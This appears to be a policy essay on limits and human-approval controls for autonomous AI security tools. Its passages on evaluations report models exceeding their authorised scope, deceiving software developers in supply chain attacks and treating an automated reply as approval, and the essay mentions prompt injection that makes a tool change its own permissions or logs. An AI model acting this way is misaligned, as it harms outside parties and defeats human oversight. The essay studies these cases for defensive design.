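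A common minimum standard removes the fast option, so each vendor gets 3. Both would therefore have reason to support a rule that neither would follow alone.

However, the table leaves out customers. A price war also leaves the companies in it worse off, as Askell and colleagues point out, but customers gain from it. Competition on speed may be similar. If the fast tool stops many more attacks and makes only a few more mistakes, an agreement to be cautious would protect vendors at their customers' expense. The game shows how vendors could end up with faster tools than they would like, but it doesn't show whether those tools are too fast.

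### Whether security vendors compete this way

There is little evidence of such a race among security vendors. Vendors do advertise speed, and Darktrace uses its story of the early-morning attack to argue against waiting for confirmation. But in a race to the bottom, vendors would also lose contracts because their tools waited, or loosen their defaults after a rival did. Neither the vendors' own material nor the SANS surveys document such a case.

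Current products also don't fit the game well. If speed always gave vendors an advantage, products that start out cautious, such as those of CrowdStrike, Google and Elastic, should have disappeared or be losing market share. A vendor can also avoid the choice in the table by selling one product with two modes, as Darktrace does. Competition would then affect the default mode and the sales pitch more than what the product can do.

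Askell and colleagues treat it as an open question whether even AI developers are in such a race. A race depends on a reward for being first, and they acknowledge that late entrants sometimes do better. The game-theoretic argument is a reason to watch vendors' defaults over time, but it would be a weak basis for regulation on its own.

### The "control deficit"

Attackers put pressure on defenders too. Four researchers at the US Army Cyber Institute at West Point, Dotterrer, Hauptman and colleagues (2026), in *Grand Challenges in Agentic AI for Cyber Operations*, describe a "control deficit", a growing gap between what AI agents can do in cyber operations and people's ability to use them responsibly. They trace it through four problems that feed one another:

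1. Agents are unreliable, hard to interpret and open to manipulation, so operators do not trust them.
2. Without trust, organisations put off using them, and rule-makers lack the experience they need to write good rules.
3. Without good rules, the same technology spreads to attackers unchecked.
4. Attackers' use of it pushes defenders to deploy agents before anyone has solved the original technical problems.

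Dotterrer and colleagues warn that a defensive agent that takes a wrong action may disrupt friendly systems or open gaps for an attacker. They want a baseline of risk-based standards for all sectors, to which each sector could add its own rules. This is close to a common minimum standard, but they do not propose particular limits for vendors. They also warn that rules written without operational experience may be too strict or too loose, which is an argument against fixing detailed limits now.

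Their analysis draws on literature and three months of weekly expert discussions and includes no new measurements. The second step looks doubtful for commercial SOCs, because Bromiley's survey found use growing quickly even as more practitioners reported shortcomings. If that pattern is general, distrust has not slowed adoption much, and organisations are gaining the experience that rule-makers need.

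The fourth step looks stronger now than when they wrote, because they described agents as struggling to sustain attacks with many stages. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (December 2026) reported that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra, had taken over a well-defended simulated company network in every completed run. The AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government body that ran the test, had disabled the models' safeguards, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than AISI had intended. The network also had no security operations centre (SOC) to respond, so the test does not show how the models would perform against active defenders, but it gives customers another reason to want tools that act quickly.

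### Starting from the worst outcome

*Public Comment Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (Siskind, Shea and Chernin, 2026) describes in more detail what a minimum standard might contain. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington policy institute, submitted it in response to NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). Siskind, Shea and Chernin regard most agent failures as "authority failures", in which an agent did something that nobody should have permitted. They argue that designers should therefore begin with the outcomes they can never accept, then ask what the agent could do at its worst and whether they have made that impossible.

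The method comes from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government laboratory. Engineers list the worst outcomes, work out how each could happen and change the design to prevent them. In the company with the stolen password, one such outcome is that nobody can log in because the tool has isolated every domain controller. A false alarm, a prompt injection or an administrator's mistake in grouping the servers could each cause this. A stricter confidence threshold helps only with the false alarm. If the tool lacks the power to isolate the last working domain controller, none of the three can produce that outcome.

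Siskind and colleagues admit that this works best for scenarios people can define in advance, and they would add monitoring and human oversight for the rest. They ask NIST to set minimum engineering requirements for which actions an agent may take, how it uses its tools, and how people contain it and control changes to it. Federal purchasing rules would make compliance compulsory and adopt the security organisation OWASP's principle of "least agency", under which an agent gets only the autonomy its task requires.

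The proposal concerns agents used by federal agencies, so applying it to every vendor of security tools is a further step. Other respondents also saw a role for government, but not necessarily that one. NIST's *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) lists guidance on implementation, sharing information and promoting standards among the roles they identified. Support for standards does not necessarily imply support for binding limits, because a standard can be very useful without forbidding any action.

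### No action on systems the customer does not control

Five limits seem the most plausible candidates for a common minimum standard. Each concerns a kind of action or a safeguard, so a committee could write it without knowing any product's error rate.

A ban on acting outside the customer's systems largely follows existing law. In the United States, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes it a crime to break into a computer and take information from it, or to damage one deliberately without authorisation. The Act has no general exception for victims pursuing an attacker. Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 also prohibits unauthorised access. A customer may block an attacker's server at its own firewall but generally may not enter that server to shut it down or delete stolen files.

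Some people want to relax this ban on "hacking back". Police are often slow and attackers are often abroad, while the victim can see the attack as it happens and might still recover or erase the stolen data. In 2017 members of Congress introduced the Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, which would have given victims a defence against prosecution for some measures outside their own networks if they notified the FBI first. Congress did not pass it.

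Opponents reply that attackers usually work through machines they have hijacked, so a counterattack may hit a clinic or a school. It may also destroy evidence, or provoke a foreign government if the attackers work for one. Automation makes identification harder because the tool must be right both that an attack is real and that the suspected machine belongs to the attacker. If the first is 95 per cent likely and the second is 60 per cent likely, the chance that both are true is only 57 per cent. Most of the harm from a mistake falls on a stranger. Someone could favour legalising some counterattacks and still want a person to decide on each one.

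The limit needs careful wording because companies control many systems they do not own. For instance, Microsoft's preview features can act on a customer's accounts at Amazon and Okta. The wording "systems the customer has authority to administer" would cover those accounts but not those of the provider's other customers.

AI models do not reliably stay within such a boundary when it is given in words. On 28 September 2026, AISI published a simulation in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked software outside the scope of a security test. Its supply chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on, involved deceiving the software's developers. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), the model completed such an attack in 29.2 per cent of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3 per cent of its runs, and GPT-5.5 never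 did. AISI then reworded its instructions so that they clearly limited the test to the listed local systems, but GPT-6 Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated target outside them.

AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such activity, and the test involved no live systems. The model may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. The 29.2 per cent figure is therefore not a failure rate for security products, which may also allow far fewer actions.

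Another test gave the opposite result. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* cites OpenAI's own finding that GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target 48 per cent of the time and GPT-6 Astra never did. The ranking of the two models evidently depends on the test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings.

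In an earlier evaluation with live internet access, AISI found that agents had also taken unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol, again without its classifiers, took the other two. OpenAI notes that the instructions named the networks in scope but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet, which AISI considers a possible cause. Clearer instructions might have helped, but the later simulation suggests that they would not be enough. A vendor would have to enforce the limit in software that the model cannot override, for example by blocking the tool's connections to out-of-scope networks.

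### No destruction of evidence or backups

Investigators need logs and copies of malicious files to work out how an attacker got in, and ransomware victims need backups to recover. A tool can usually contain an attack without destroying any of these, by quarantining a file instead of deleting it or isolating a computer instead of wiping it. A ban on destroying them would therefore rarely allow an attack to spread, and it would prevent some of the mistakes that are hardest to reverse.

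Siskind and colleagues do not list this limit, but it follows from their method because few organisations could accept losing every backup. Zeltser's separate treatment of deletion supports a similar conclusion. An absolute ban would cause some problems, since backups can contain the attacker's software and companies must sometimes delete personal data. The rule could therefore forbid the tool to delete such material on its own but let authorised staff do it.

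### No change to the tool's own permissions or logs

Every other limit depends on preventing a tool from changing its own permissions or logs. A tool that can give itself new permissions can escape its restrictions, and one that can edit its logs can leave investigators with a false account of what happened. An attacker could use prompt injection to make the tool grant access or remove a record, so the danger exists even if the tool has no harmful intention.

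Several companies have asked for safeguards of this kind. *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the Technology Policy Institute's summary of replies to NIST, lists CrowdStrike, Elastic, the AI company Perplexity and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, as wanting at least one enforcement layer outside the model. The layer would be deterministic, meaning it applies fixed rules and gives the same answer every time. The support of CrowdStrike and Elastic suggests that vendors of security tools could accept such a requirement. However, they were commenting on agents in general, and they may not want a law that requires the safeguard.

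The layer should sit outside the model because defences inside it often fail. Dotterrer and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind defeated 12 published defences against manipulation, with success rates above 90 per cent. A separate system that holds the permissions can refuse a forbidden request even when an attacker has fully misled the model.

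This limit need not stop a tool from learning or updating its detection rules, but it would have to distinguish those updates from changes to what the tool may do. The distinction can be hard to make, since a new detection rule may trigger containment where the old rules would not have.

### Approval for irreversible or wide-reaching actions

Zeltser advises organisations to require approval for riskier actions, as does Microsoft's white paper, and Reavis questions whether an AI should take irreversible actions freely. A common minimum standard would make some version of this advice compulsory.

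"Wide-reaching" needs a numerical definition, because many small actions can add up to a large one. If a faulty detection rule mistook a routine software update for an attack, the tool might isolate 2,000 laptops one by one, and each isolation would comply with a limit written for a single laptop. A cap on the number or share of machines isolated within an hour would limit the damage. The cap would do the most harm in a real ransomware attack, when hundreds of machines may need isolating at once. That risk would make it hard for a committee to choose one number for both a shop with ten computers and a bank with 50,000.

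The rule must also define approval. In AISI's simulation, GPT-6 Astra often asked for permission before attacking and received an automated reply to use its best judgement. Help Net Security reports that the model sometimes took this as consent, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A workable rule would require a named person to approve a specific action and software outside the model to check that this had happened.

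Security agents particularly need such a rule. Dotterrer and colleagues recommend Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", which advises against giving one agent access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the power to take consequential actions at the same time. A SOC agent that reads staff email, examines an attacker's files and isolates computers has all three. It would be useless as an investigator without the data or the files, so its power to act is the natural thing to restrict.

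### A working stop and rollback

Customers also need to be able to stop a tool and reverse what it has done. Siskind and colleagues want NIST to set a requirement for operational containment, which comes close to meeting the need to stop a tool. According to the Technology Policy Institute, a large group of respondents, including Okta, want agents to have their own verifiable identities and permissions that people can withdraw at machine speed. Withdrawing a tool's permissions stops further actions but does not reconnect the computers it has already isolated, so a product needs a way to reverse actions as well as a way to stop them.

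As a behavioural limit, the rule would forbid a tool from acting alone unless a person could stop it and undo the action. Vendors would have to show that the stop and undo functions work under bad conditions. For example, if the tool has isolated the server that handles logins, staff need a way to release the server without logging in through it. Rollback also has to be selective. If a tool disabled 40 accounts and 39 of them were harmless, restoring all 40 together would let the attacker back in.

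A stop control creates a risk, because an intruder could use it to switch off the security tool. Microsoft requires customers to open a support case to turn off its attack disruption. This protects them if an administrator account is hijacked, but may be slow when the tool is causing the damage. One solution is to let one authorised person pause containment for a short time, with an alert to colleagues, and require a second person to approve a longer pause.

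## The case for common controls without common limits

Under a middle position, every product would offer the same kinds of control and keep the same kinds of record, but each customer would choose the settings. The hospital could make its tool wait for approval before isolating a server, while the owner of the laptop could let the same tool act immediately.

A committee could write a standard for common controls without knowing any product's error rate or any customer's costs. An inspector could test a control by setting a product to wait for approval and seeing whether it waits. Administrators would have less to relearn when they changed products, and they could tell when a tool acts without approval, even if a label like Microsoft's "Semi" doesn't make that clear.

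Some vendors already sell products that work roughly this way. Help Net Security's *Conifers rolls out AI-powered SOC for unified security operations and automated response* (2026) describes a product whose customers define its scope, authority and guardrails, then widen its autonomy as they gain confidence in it. This description comes from the vendor, and other vendors offer different controls under different names. Two industry groups founded in 2026 want to agree on a common design.

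### The Agentic SOC Alliance

ExtraHop, which sells software that monitors network traffic, launched the Agentic SOC Alliance in July 2026 with 14 other companies. They include CrowdStrike, several vendors of AI for SOCs, and LangChain, which makes software for building agents. ExtraHop (2026) sets out a design with three layers, called context, harness and model.

Context is a constantly updated map of the customer's devices, accounts and connections, which agents consult instead of searching raw logs. In the 2 a.m. case, the map might show that the laptop belongs to an accountant and that the machine it is probing is a domain controller. The model interprets this evidence and proposes a response.

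The harness is the software that carries out the agents' work and determines what they may do. It holds the permissions, sends requests for human approval to the right person and keeps the audit trail. If the model proposed isolating the domain controller, the harness would look up the customer's rule for servers, page the person on call and record the answer. The harness therefore contains all the controls that matter for this dispute. A harness that applies fixed rules is also the kind of enforcement layer outside the model that CrowdStrike and others recommended to NIST.

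ExtraHop argues that a customer can replace the model without rebuilding trust from scratch, because the permissions stay in the harness. That is true of what the tool is allowed to do, but the new model may be less accurate. Suppose a tool isolates 200 laptops a year without approval, and 1 in 100 of those isolations is wrongful. If a new model gets 1 in 20 wrong, the customer will have ten wrongful isolations a year instead of two, under the same permissions.

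In ExtraHop's *The SOC Needs a New Operating Model* (2026), chief executive Greg Clark comes closer to a behavioural limit. He describes analysts "in the loop on containment" and a manager who oversees the agents as a group. But he presents this as part of a recommended design, not a requirement for members' products.

The alliance has announced much more than it has tested. At the launch, ExtraHop promised that members "will validate" the requirements and called the design a starting point. CyberScoop's *The SOC wasn't built for this* summarises a later interview in which Clark listed publishing vendor-neutral standards and benchmarks among the next steps. ExtraHop compares nearly 100 AI models in an internal "arena", but that tests the models' reasoning, not the members' harnesses. In late October 2026, the group's own web page, ExtraHop's *The Agentic SOC Alliance*, listed the same 15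 members and the three layers but had no requirements document or test results.

Until such a document exists, vendors can use "human approval routing" to mean very different things. One vendor's tool might wait all night for an answer, while another's might send an email and go ahead after five minutes. Armadin, a founding member, offers to test the design against realistic simulated attacks. These tests would be valuable, but a tool could stop every attack and still act without the approval its customer had required.

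### The Blueprint Alliance's six principles

Okta, which sells software for managing logins and permissions, announced the Blueprint Alliance in September 2026. Its 12 founding members include Amazon's cloud business, Google Cloud, Salesforce and CrowdStrike. Their design covers all kinds of AI agents, and Campus Technology's *Industry Alliance Targets Common Security Model for AI Agents* (2026) notes that it deals more with how companies govern agents than with how they build them. An AI security tool could be one of the controlled agents or one of the products that control them.

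SC Media lists six principles from the alliance's website. A tester could check only two of them as written.

| Principle | Checkable as written? | What a tester could do, or would need |
|---|---|---|
| Every agent is a distinct security identity | Yes | Try to run two agents under one identity |
| Access is scoped to the task, not standing | Partly | See whether access ends with the task; needs a definition of "task" |
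| Delegation is traceable end-to-end | Yes | Have one agent pass work to another, then trace it back to a person |
| Runtime behavior is monitored, not just provisioned | Partly | Confirm that monitoring exists; needs a measure of what it must catch |
| Containment is instant and reversible | No | Needs a time limit and a list of what staff must be able to restore |
| Governance adapts at the velocity of AI | No | Needs a concrete duty, such as a review after each model change |

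The second principle is particularly awkward for security tools. An agent that drafts a report needs access for an hour, but one that monitors the network needs it permanently, and a vendor could accurately describe that permanent access as "scoped to the task".

In the fifth principle, "containment" means stopping an agent that has gone wrong, not an attacker. Whether staff can stop an agent instantly depends on how it gets its access. Agents often carry a token, a temporary digital pass that other systems accept until it expires. Suppose an agent gets a one-hour token at 2:00 and staff order it to stop at 2:10. If the order only prevents the agent from getting new tokens, the agent could keep working for another 50 minutes.

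SC Media's *Okta enhances AI agent security with new platform features and Blueprint Alliance* reported that when the alliance began, Okta was still planning the version of its "kill switch" that would revoke active tokens and end sessions. According to The Paypers' *ServiceNow launches AI governance alliance with Stripe*, Okta and the software company ServiceNow can together block new token requests from an agent that exceeds its intended scope, but they still describe a kill switch that works across different companies' platforms as an aim. A testable definition of an "instant" stop might require every connected system to reject the agent's actions within ten seconds of the stop order.

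"Reversible" is ambiguous too. Okta (2026) describes restoring a stopped agent in stages, with fresh checks on its identity and a record of each step. This is sensible if an attacker may have hijacked the agent, but it does not reconnect any computers that the agent wrongly isolated. A company using the agent would also be without it until the checks finished, so a security product needs limits on how long it takes both to stop the agent and to restore it.

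The members have promised to test whether their products work together and to publish the results regularly. In an interview at the German security fair it-sa later in the year, an Okta manager still described a standard as the alliance's goal (ap Verlag's *TechTalk*, 2026).

### A sample specification

Zeltser gives security leaders a list of questions about what each AI tool can enforce, and they are more precise than either alliance's published material. He asks, for example, whether a tool can wait for approval from a particular person and whether the customer will know when its model changes. With a test attached to each, his questions could become a short specification:

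1. The customer can set the tool's autonomy separately for each type of action and each group of machines. The tester lets the tool isolate laptops alone, requires approval for servers and triggers the same alert on both. The tool must isolate the laptop and wait on the server.
2. The tool waits for approval from a person the customer has named, or from a named deputy. The tester sends approvals from another employee's account and from an automated mailbox. The tool must reject both.
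3. The approval request shows the exact action, its target and the evidence. The tester approves the isolation of one laptop and then adds a second laptop to the target list. The tool must ask again.
4. A log records what the tool did, when, on whose behalf and with whose approval. The tester reconstructs ten actions from the log alone, then tells the tool to delete an entry. The deletion must fail.
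5. The vendor notifies the customer before changing the AI model. The tester changes the model in a trial account and checks that the notice arrives first and names the new version.

The first clause mentions groups of machines because action types alone are too broad. Zeltser's "write" class covers changes that the AI can undo on its own, which could include isolating either a laptop or a domain controller. With one setting for the whole class, a customer would have to either require approval to isolate any laptop or let the tool cut off the domain controller that handles logins without approval.

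The fifth clause would be the hardest to write. A vendor can change a tool's behaviour without replacing the model, by rewriting its instructions or lowering a detection threshold. But customers who were notified of every small adjustment would soon stop reading the notices. The vendor could instead run the tool on a fixed set of, say, 1,000 old alerts after each change and notify customers whenever more than ten verdicts differ. The cutoff of ten is arbitrary, but customers would hear about the changes that affect decisions.

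At least one major product would have to change. Microsoft's attack disruption has no approval step, so it would fail at least the first two clauses.

None of the five clauses sets how cautious a customer must be. A small company with nobody on call could give the tool control of every server and still be using a compliant product.

### Making one restriction work across products

A company with five security tools would still have to enter the same restriction five times. Two open formats from the standards body OASIS could reduce that work. OpenC2 is a common language for single commands. Each command names an action, such as "deny" or "contain", and a target, such as a file or a network address. The receiving product translates the command into its own instructions. CACAO is a common format for whole playbooks, covering their conditions and their steps, including any that a person must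 perform.

With OpenC2, the company could place a checkpoint between its tools and the systems they act on. One rule there might hold every "contain" command aimed at a domain controller until the on-call engineer approves it. The rule would cover all five tools because they would all send the command in the same format. With CACAO, the company could write the approval into the playbook, so that a server is isolated only after the engineer says yes. Any product that ran the playbook correctly would stop for approval at the same step.

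However, a common format cannot restrain a tool that can bypass the checkpoint by isolating machines through its vendor's own software. The company would have to remove that direct access, and the vendor might not allow it. Vendors must also agree on what each term means in practice. Microsoft's "contain" leaves a user's account active, but another vendor's tool could take a much more disruptive action in response to the same term.

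It is unclear how many companies use OpenC2 or CACAO, but the alliances' plans suggest that neither has become the obvious choice. The Blueprint Alliance names four formats for its tests: MCP, which connects agents to software tools; OCSF, for security logs; and SSF and CAEP, which carry warnings about accounts and login sessions. Clark's account of the Agentic SOC Alliance's design also mentions MCP, but neither alliance's list includes OpenC2 or CACAO.

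The omission matters because products that can exchange warnings may still lack a common way to receive a customer's instructions. Jeremy Kirk, who directs threat intelligence at Okta, gave SC Media an example in which CrowdStrike's product sends a warning about a risk to Okta's. The customer could decide in advance whether Okta's software should then demand another identity check or log the user out. This fits the middle position well, since the products share the warning and the customer chooses the response. But the customer still has no common way to tell every product that a particular server is off limits without approval.

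### Every control present and every control off

A vendor could satisfy all five clauses of the specification and still ship a product set to require no approvals. The customer could change that setting, but Crowley's survey suggests many might not. Controls also do little for the patient whose treatment stops, because the patient cannot change the hospital's settings. In the game between two vendors, both could still sell the fast tool, because a control that buyers leave off does not change either vendor's profits.

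Neither alliance's launch announcement fixes any default settings. Clark in effect answers, as CyberScoop summarises him, that customers will be careful. He says most now run agents in an "investigate mode" while analysts check the results. He expects them to let agents carry out bounded responses once governance and audit trails make them confident enough, and to keep a person firmly in the loop for systems such as trading floors. Kohgadai's small survey offers some support, but customers who have never opened the settings page have not chosen their settings carefully.

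The Blueprint Alliance's answer is somewhat better because its principle that access should match the task does restrict settings. A product that gave every agent permanent access to everything would violate it. But the principle does not specify which actions need a person's approval.

A standard could partly solve the problem by banning defaults for the most disruptive actions. The tool would not isolate servers or disable administrators' accounts until the customer had chosen whether it should act alone, ask first or never act. This would preserve the customer's freedom while ensuring that somebody had made the choice. The list of these actions would have to be short. With five types of action and four groups of machines, an administrator would face 20 questions during installation and might choose whichever answers finished it fastest. A forced choice also would not protect outsiders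 from a customer who deliberately chose badly.

### Vendors writing their own rules

The members of both alliances sell the products that their rules would cover. ExtraHop sells context, which it calls the layer on which the rest of the design depends. LangChain and another founding member, Kindo, each present their own software as the harness. Clark is also a managing partner of Crosspoint Capital, an investment firm that led a funding round for ReversingLabs, another founding member. Okta introduced its blueprint in March 2026, six months before the Blueprint Alliance was formed, and described its own product as the blueprint's "first and best implementation".

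Clark says the Agentic SOC Alliance is "not a marketing coalition". He argues that open interfaces let customers choose each layer on its merits and hold every vendor to the same standard. Okta's executives told SC Media that they were not seeking dominance and that nobody else had taken the initiative. Sandeep Kumbhat, a technology chief at Okta, added that the members would build nothing proprietary and would share signals over existing protocols. Gayton (2026) reports in *Okta advances agentic AI security through Blueprint Alliance* that another Okta executive argued customers need help faster than any one company could provide it.

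These replies are partly right. Vendors know how their products fail, and a standard written without them might be impossible to implement. Open protocols also make it harder for one company to lock the others out. But a requirement can favour the company that wrote it even when every interface is open. A rule that every SOC must have a live map of its network would create customers for ExtraHop, whereas any vendor could build a tool that waits for a named person's approval.

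Microsoft, Okta's largest competitor in managing logins, belongs to neither alliance, so their rules would not apply to its attack disruption feature unless it chose to adopt them. Microsoft does sponsor an older group, the Coalition for Secure AI, alongside Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Overlapping groups could easily produce more than one set of common controls, and antitrust law limits how far competitors may go in agreeing on such controls.

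Customers have a small role so far. GE Appliances and the charity World Central Kitchen advise the Blueprint Alliance but are not founding members. ServiceNow's own alliance goes further in checking products, which must pass qualification and certification before ServiceNow lists them. But ServiceNow runs that process itself, for products that work with its own platform. Members of the Agentic SOC Alliance and the Blueprint Alliance also plan to do the testing themselves.

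## Does human approval work when attacks take minutes?

All three positions include prior approval, as an optional setting, a required control or a compulsory step. Requiring approval makes sense only if the approver can recognise a wrongful action and answer before the attacker has done the damage.

### How fast attackers move

Companies that investigate break-ins publish yearly figures on attackers' speed, but they time different things. CrowdStrike's *Global Threat Report* (2026) gives the "breakout time", which is how long an intruder takes to move from the first machine to another. Palo Alto Networks' *2026 Unit 42 Global Incident Response Report* (2026) gives the time to data theft. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), from Google's Mandiant, reports how soon one criminal group hands its access to another and how long intruders go unnoticed. CrowdStrike's later *Threat Hunting Report*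 (2026) measures how soon attackers exploit a software flaw after someone publishes working attack code for it.

| Time | From | To | Cases counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 minutes on average, 27 seconds at the fastest | First access | Move to another machine | Criminal intrusions that CrowdStrike observed in 2025 |
| 72 minutes | First access | Data theft | Fastest quarter of intrusions that Palo Alto Networks investigated, October 2024 to September 2025 |
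| 22 seconds (median) | First access | Hand-off to a second criminal group | Mandiant's 2025 investigations that involved a hand-off |
| 14 days (median) | Start of the intrusion | Detection | Mandiant's 2025 investigations |
| Under 48 hours in 88 per cent of cases | Publication of attack code | Exploitation of the flaw | Exploitation that CrowdStrike observed, January to June 2026 |

These figures are measured from when the attacker gets in, but nobody can approve a response until the tool has raised an alert, so a defender has less time than that to decide. If the alert comes ten minutes into an intrusion with the average breakout time, 19 minutes remain. In the fastest intrusion no person could have answered in time. Approval would probably also have come too late in a case from the *Threat Hunting Report*, in which a criminal group went from taking over an account to stealing data in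 under five minutes.

The 22-second figure measures how quickly one group of attackers hands off access to another, a pattern that appeared in only 9 per cent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Kutscher explains that the first group often installs the second group's software during the initial infection, so the second group may not have stolen or encrypted anything after 22 seconds. The 72-minute figure applies only to the fastest 25 per cent of intrusions, which had taken 285 minutes a year earlier, according to KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026).

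Some attackers move slowly. Mandiant found that espionage went unnoticed for a median of 122 days, and another 15 minutes for approval would rarely change the outcome of such a case. All three firms sell help with fast attacks, and the cases they see are not a random sample.

### Hours to patch and minutes to contain

The 48-hour figure applies to patching rather than containment. It is how soon a company needs to repair a flaw after attack code becomes public, which usually leaves time for a person to check the repair. If an AI security tool writes a patch six hours after the code is published and an engineer spends three hours testing and approving it, the patch is in place after nine hours.

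Companies' change schedules are a bigger obstacle than the time engineers need to review a change. Smith (2026), in *The Collective Cyber Defense letter wrote your next vendor questionnaire*, points out that 48 hours is shorter than most change windows, the scheduled periods in which companies alter live systems. A company that approves changes only on Thursdays will often miss a 48-hour deadline. A standard could therefore require human approval for code changes without adding much delay, provided that customers can approve urgent ones the same day.

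Defenders can't count on having the full 48 hours. CrowdStrike reports that two groups linked to China attacked a web application flaw within 24 hours of its disclosure. Mandiant estimates the mean time to exploit a flaw at minus seven days, meaning that attackers on average started using a flaw a week before a patch existed. During that time, defenders have no patch to approve and can only block or contain the attack.

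The 88 per cent is a share of the exploitation CrowdStrike saw, so it excludes flaws that nobody attacked. SiliconANGLE's *CrowdStrike finds AI systems under direct attack as exploit windows shrink* (2026) reports that the figures now include automated attacks, whereas earlier editions counted only intrusions carried out by hand. This change could easily raise the share of exploitation that comes early. Much early activity is also harmless in itself. In the first 24 hours after a researcher published attack code for a Linux flaw in April 2026, about 94 per cent of the events CrowdStrike detected related to testing.

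### Fifteen minutes to approve and ten to attack

A delay of minutes can determine whether containment works. In the case of the stolen password, suppose the tool sends the on-call engineer a request at 2:00 to disable the accountant's account. The attacker creates a new administrator account at 2:10, and the engineer approves the request at 2:15. The engineer made the right decision, but the attacker can now use the new account instead.

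Now suppose the tool disables the account at 2:00 and the engineer looks at the case at 2:15. If the attack is real, the tool has already stopped it. If the accountant was only travelling, the engineer restores the account and the accountant has lost 15 minutes of access. The engineer takes just as long in both versions, but here the attacker gains nothing from the delay.

An average approval time is a poor guide to how often approval comes too late. If half of approvals take five minutes and half take 25, the average is still 15, but the engineer now beats this attacker half the time. Smith advises buyers to ask vendors for their median and 95th-percentile times to contain an attack. A standard that relied on approval could have customers measure their own staff the same way, similar to the check in nuclear rules on whether operators have enough time to act.

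A person who approves many actions also has little time for each. Handling 400 requests in an eight-hour shift leaves 72 seconds for each, with no breaks or other work. If a careful check takes five minutes, 400 checks take more than 33 hours, and the company needs five people on the shift. Requests also arrive in bursts. If one attack produces 20 requests at once and each takes 72 seconds, a single reviewer answers the last one after 24 minutes.

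Few companies would see 400 containment requests in a shift if the tool needed approval only to contain servers. But Mohsin and colleagues cite a figure of 4,484 alerts a day for a SOC, which would produce 400 requests a day if one alert in eleven led to a request. Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, contrasts someone who reviews ten outputs a day, and can read closely and object, with someone who reviews 100,000 and approves whatever arrives. The number of requests depends partly on how the tool is designed, so a rule requiring approval for every action could weaken the approvals that matter most.

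### Why checking gets worse

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation leaves people to watch for rare failures, which they do badly, and takes away the practice they would need to step in. Parasuraman and Manzey, reviewing later experiments in 2010, attributed over-trust largely to attention. People with several things to do look less closely at an aid that has usually been right, whether they are experts or novices. An approver who has found nothing wrong with 99 requests has little reason to look hard at the next, so a more accurate tool can get less careful supervision.

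*Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarises two kinds of error that over-trust causes. People follow wrong advice (errors of commission), or they miss a problem because the aid did not flag it (errors of omission). Prior approval can catch only the tool's wrong proposals, since nobody asks the approver about an attack that the tool has dismissed as harmless.

Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 SOC practitioners from 17 organisations for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. False alarms have long been the main complaint in SOCs, but these practitioners feared that relying too much on AI would make them miss attacks.

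### Experiments with security analysts

The most informative experiment is a Microsoft test of its own product, reported in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025). In it, 167 professional analysts each sorted 25 reported emails into malicious and harmless. One group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdict and explanation for each email, and a control group of 52 worked without them. A third group got the emails in the agent's order of priority without knowing that an agent was involved.

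The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono falsified its verdicts on two emails in each analyst's queue, marking one malicious email as harmless and one harmless email as malicious. He told the analysts who saw the verdicts that about 80 per cent of "malicious" verdicts and 95 per cent of "not malicious" verdicts were correct.

When the agent wrongly called an attack harmless, 46 per cent of the analysts who saw its verdict missed the attack, compared with 17 per cent of the control group. Seeing the verdict evidently made them less careful. When the agent wrongly called a harmless email malicious, 54 per cent of those who saw its verdict made the same mistake, compared with 48 per cent of the control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Bono concludes that analysts did not automatically accept the agent's verdict that an email was malicious.

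That conclusion is fair, but it does little to support prior approval. Approving a containment action in effect means checking a verdict of "malicious", and the analysts accepted more than half of the false verdicts. This may be because the harmless emails were hard to judge in the 50 to 57 seconds that analysts spent on the average email, which is less than the 72 seconds in the example of 400 requests. Over-trust was not the main reason, because the control group did almost as badly.

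Approvers also reject correct proposals. Analysts who saw the agent's verdicts disagreed with 12 per cent of its correct "malicious" ones. Suppose an approver with the same error rates handles 400 containment requests from a tool that is right 99 per cent of the time. The approver would stop about two of the four wrongful actions and refuse about 48 of the 396 correct ones. Even before counting the delay, approval would be worthwhile only if a wrongful action did at least about 26 times as much harm as refusing a correct one.

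If the tool is right only 80 per cent of the time, the approver stops about 37 wrongful actions and refuses about 38 correct ones. Approval is then worthwhile if a wrongful action does slightly more harm than refusing a correct one. Prior approval is therefore most useful for inaccurate tools and for actions whose mistakes are very harmful.

These rates may not carry over to containment. An approver who knew that a tool was right 99 per cent of the time would probably refuse fewer of its proposals, good and bad. An analyst in a real SOC can also phone the accountant to check. Bono used only five different harmless emails for the false "malicious" verdicts, and he gave analysts four points for identifying a malicious email but only one point for identifying a harmless email, which may have encouraged them to judge emails malicious.

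In a field study, analysts were much more willing to overrule an AI. For *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI assistant for a university's SOC and examined 108 tickets on which six experienced analysts had used it. The analysts reused at least part of the assistant's text in 91 per cent of the tickets, but they deleted its recommended action from 34 of the 70 tickets that it had not classified as benign.

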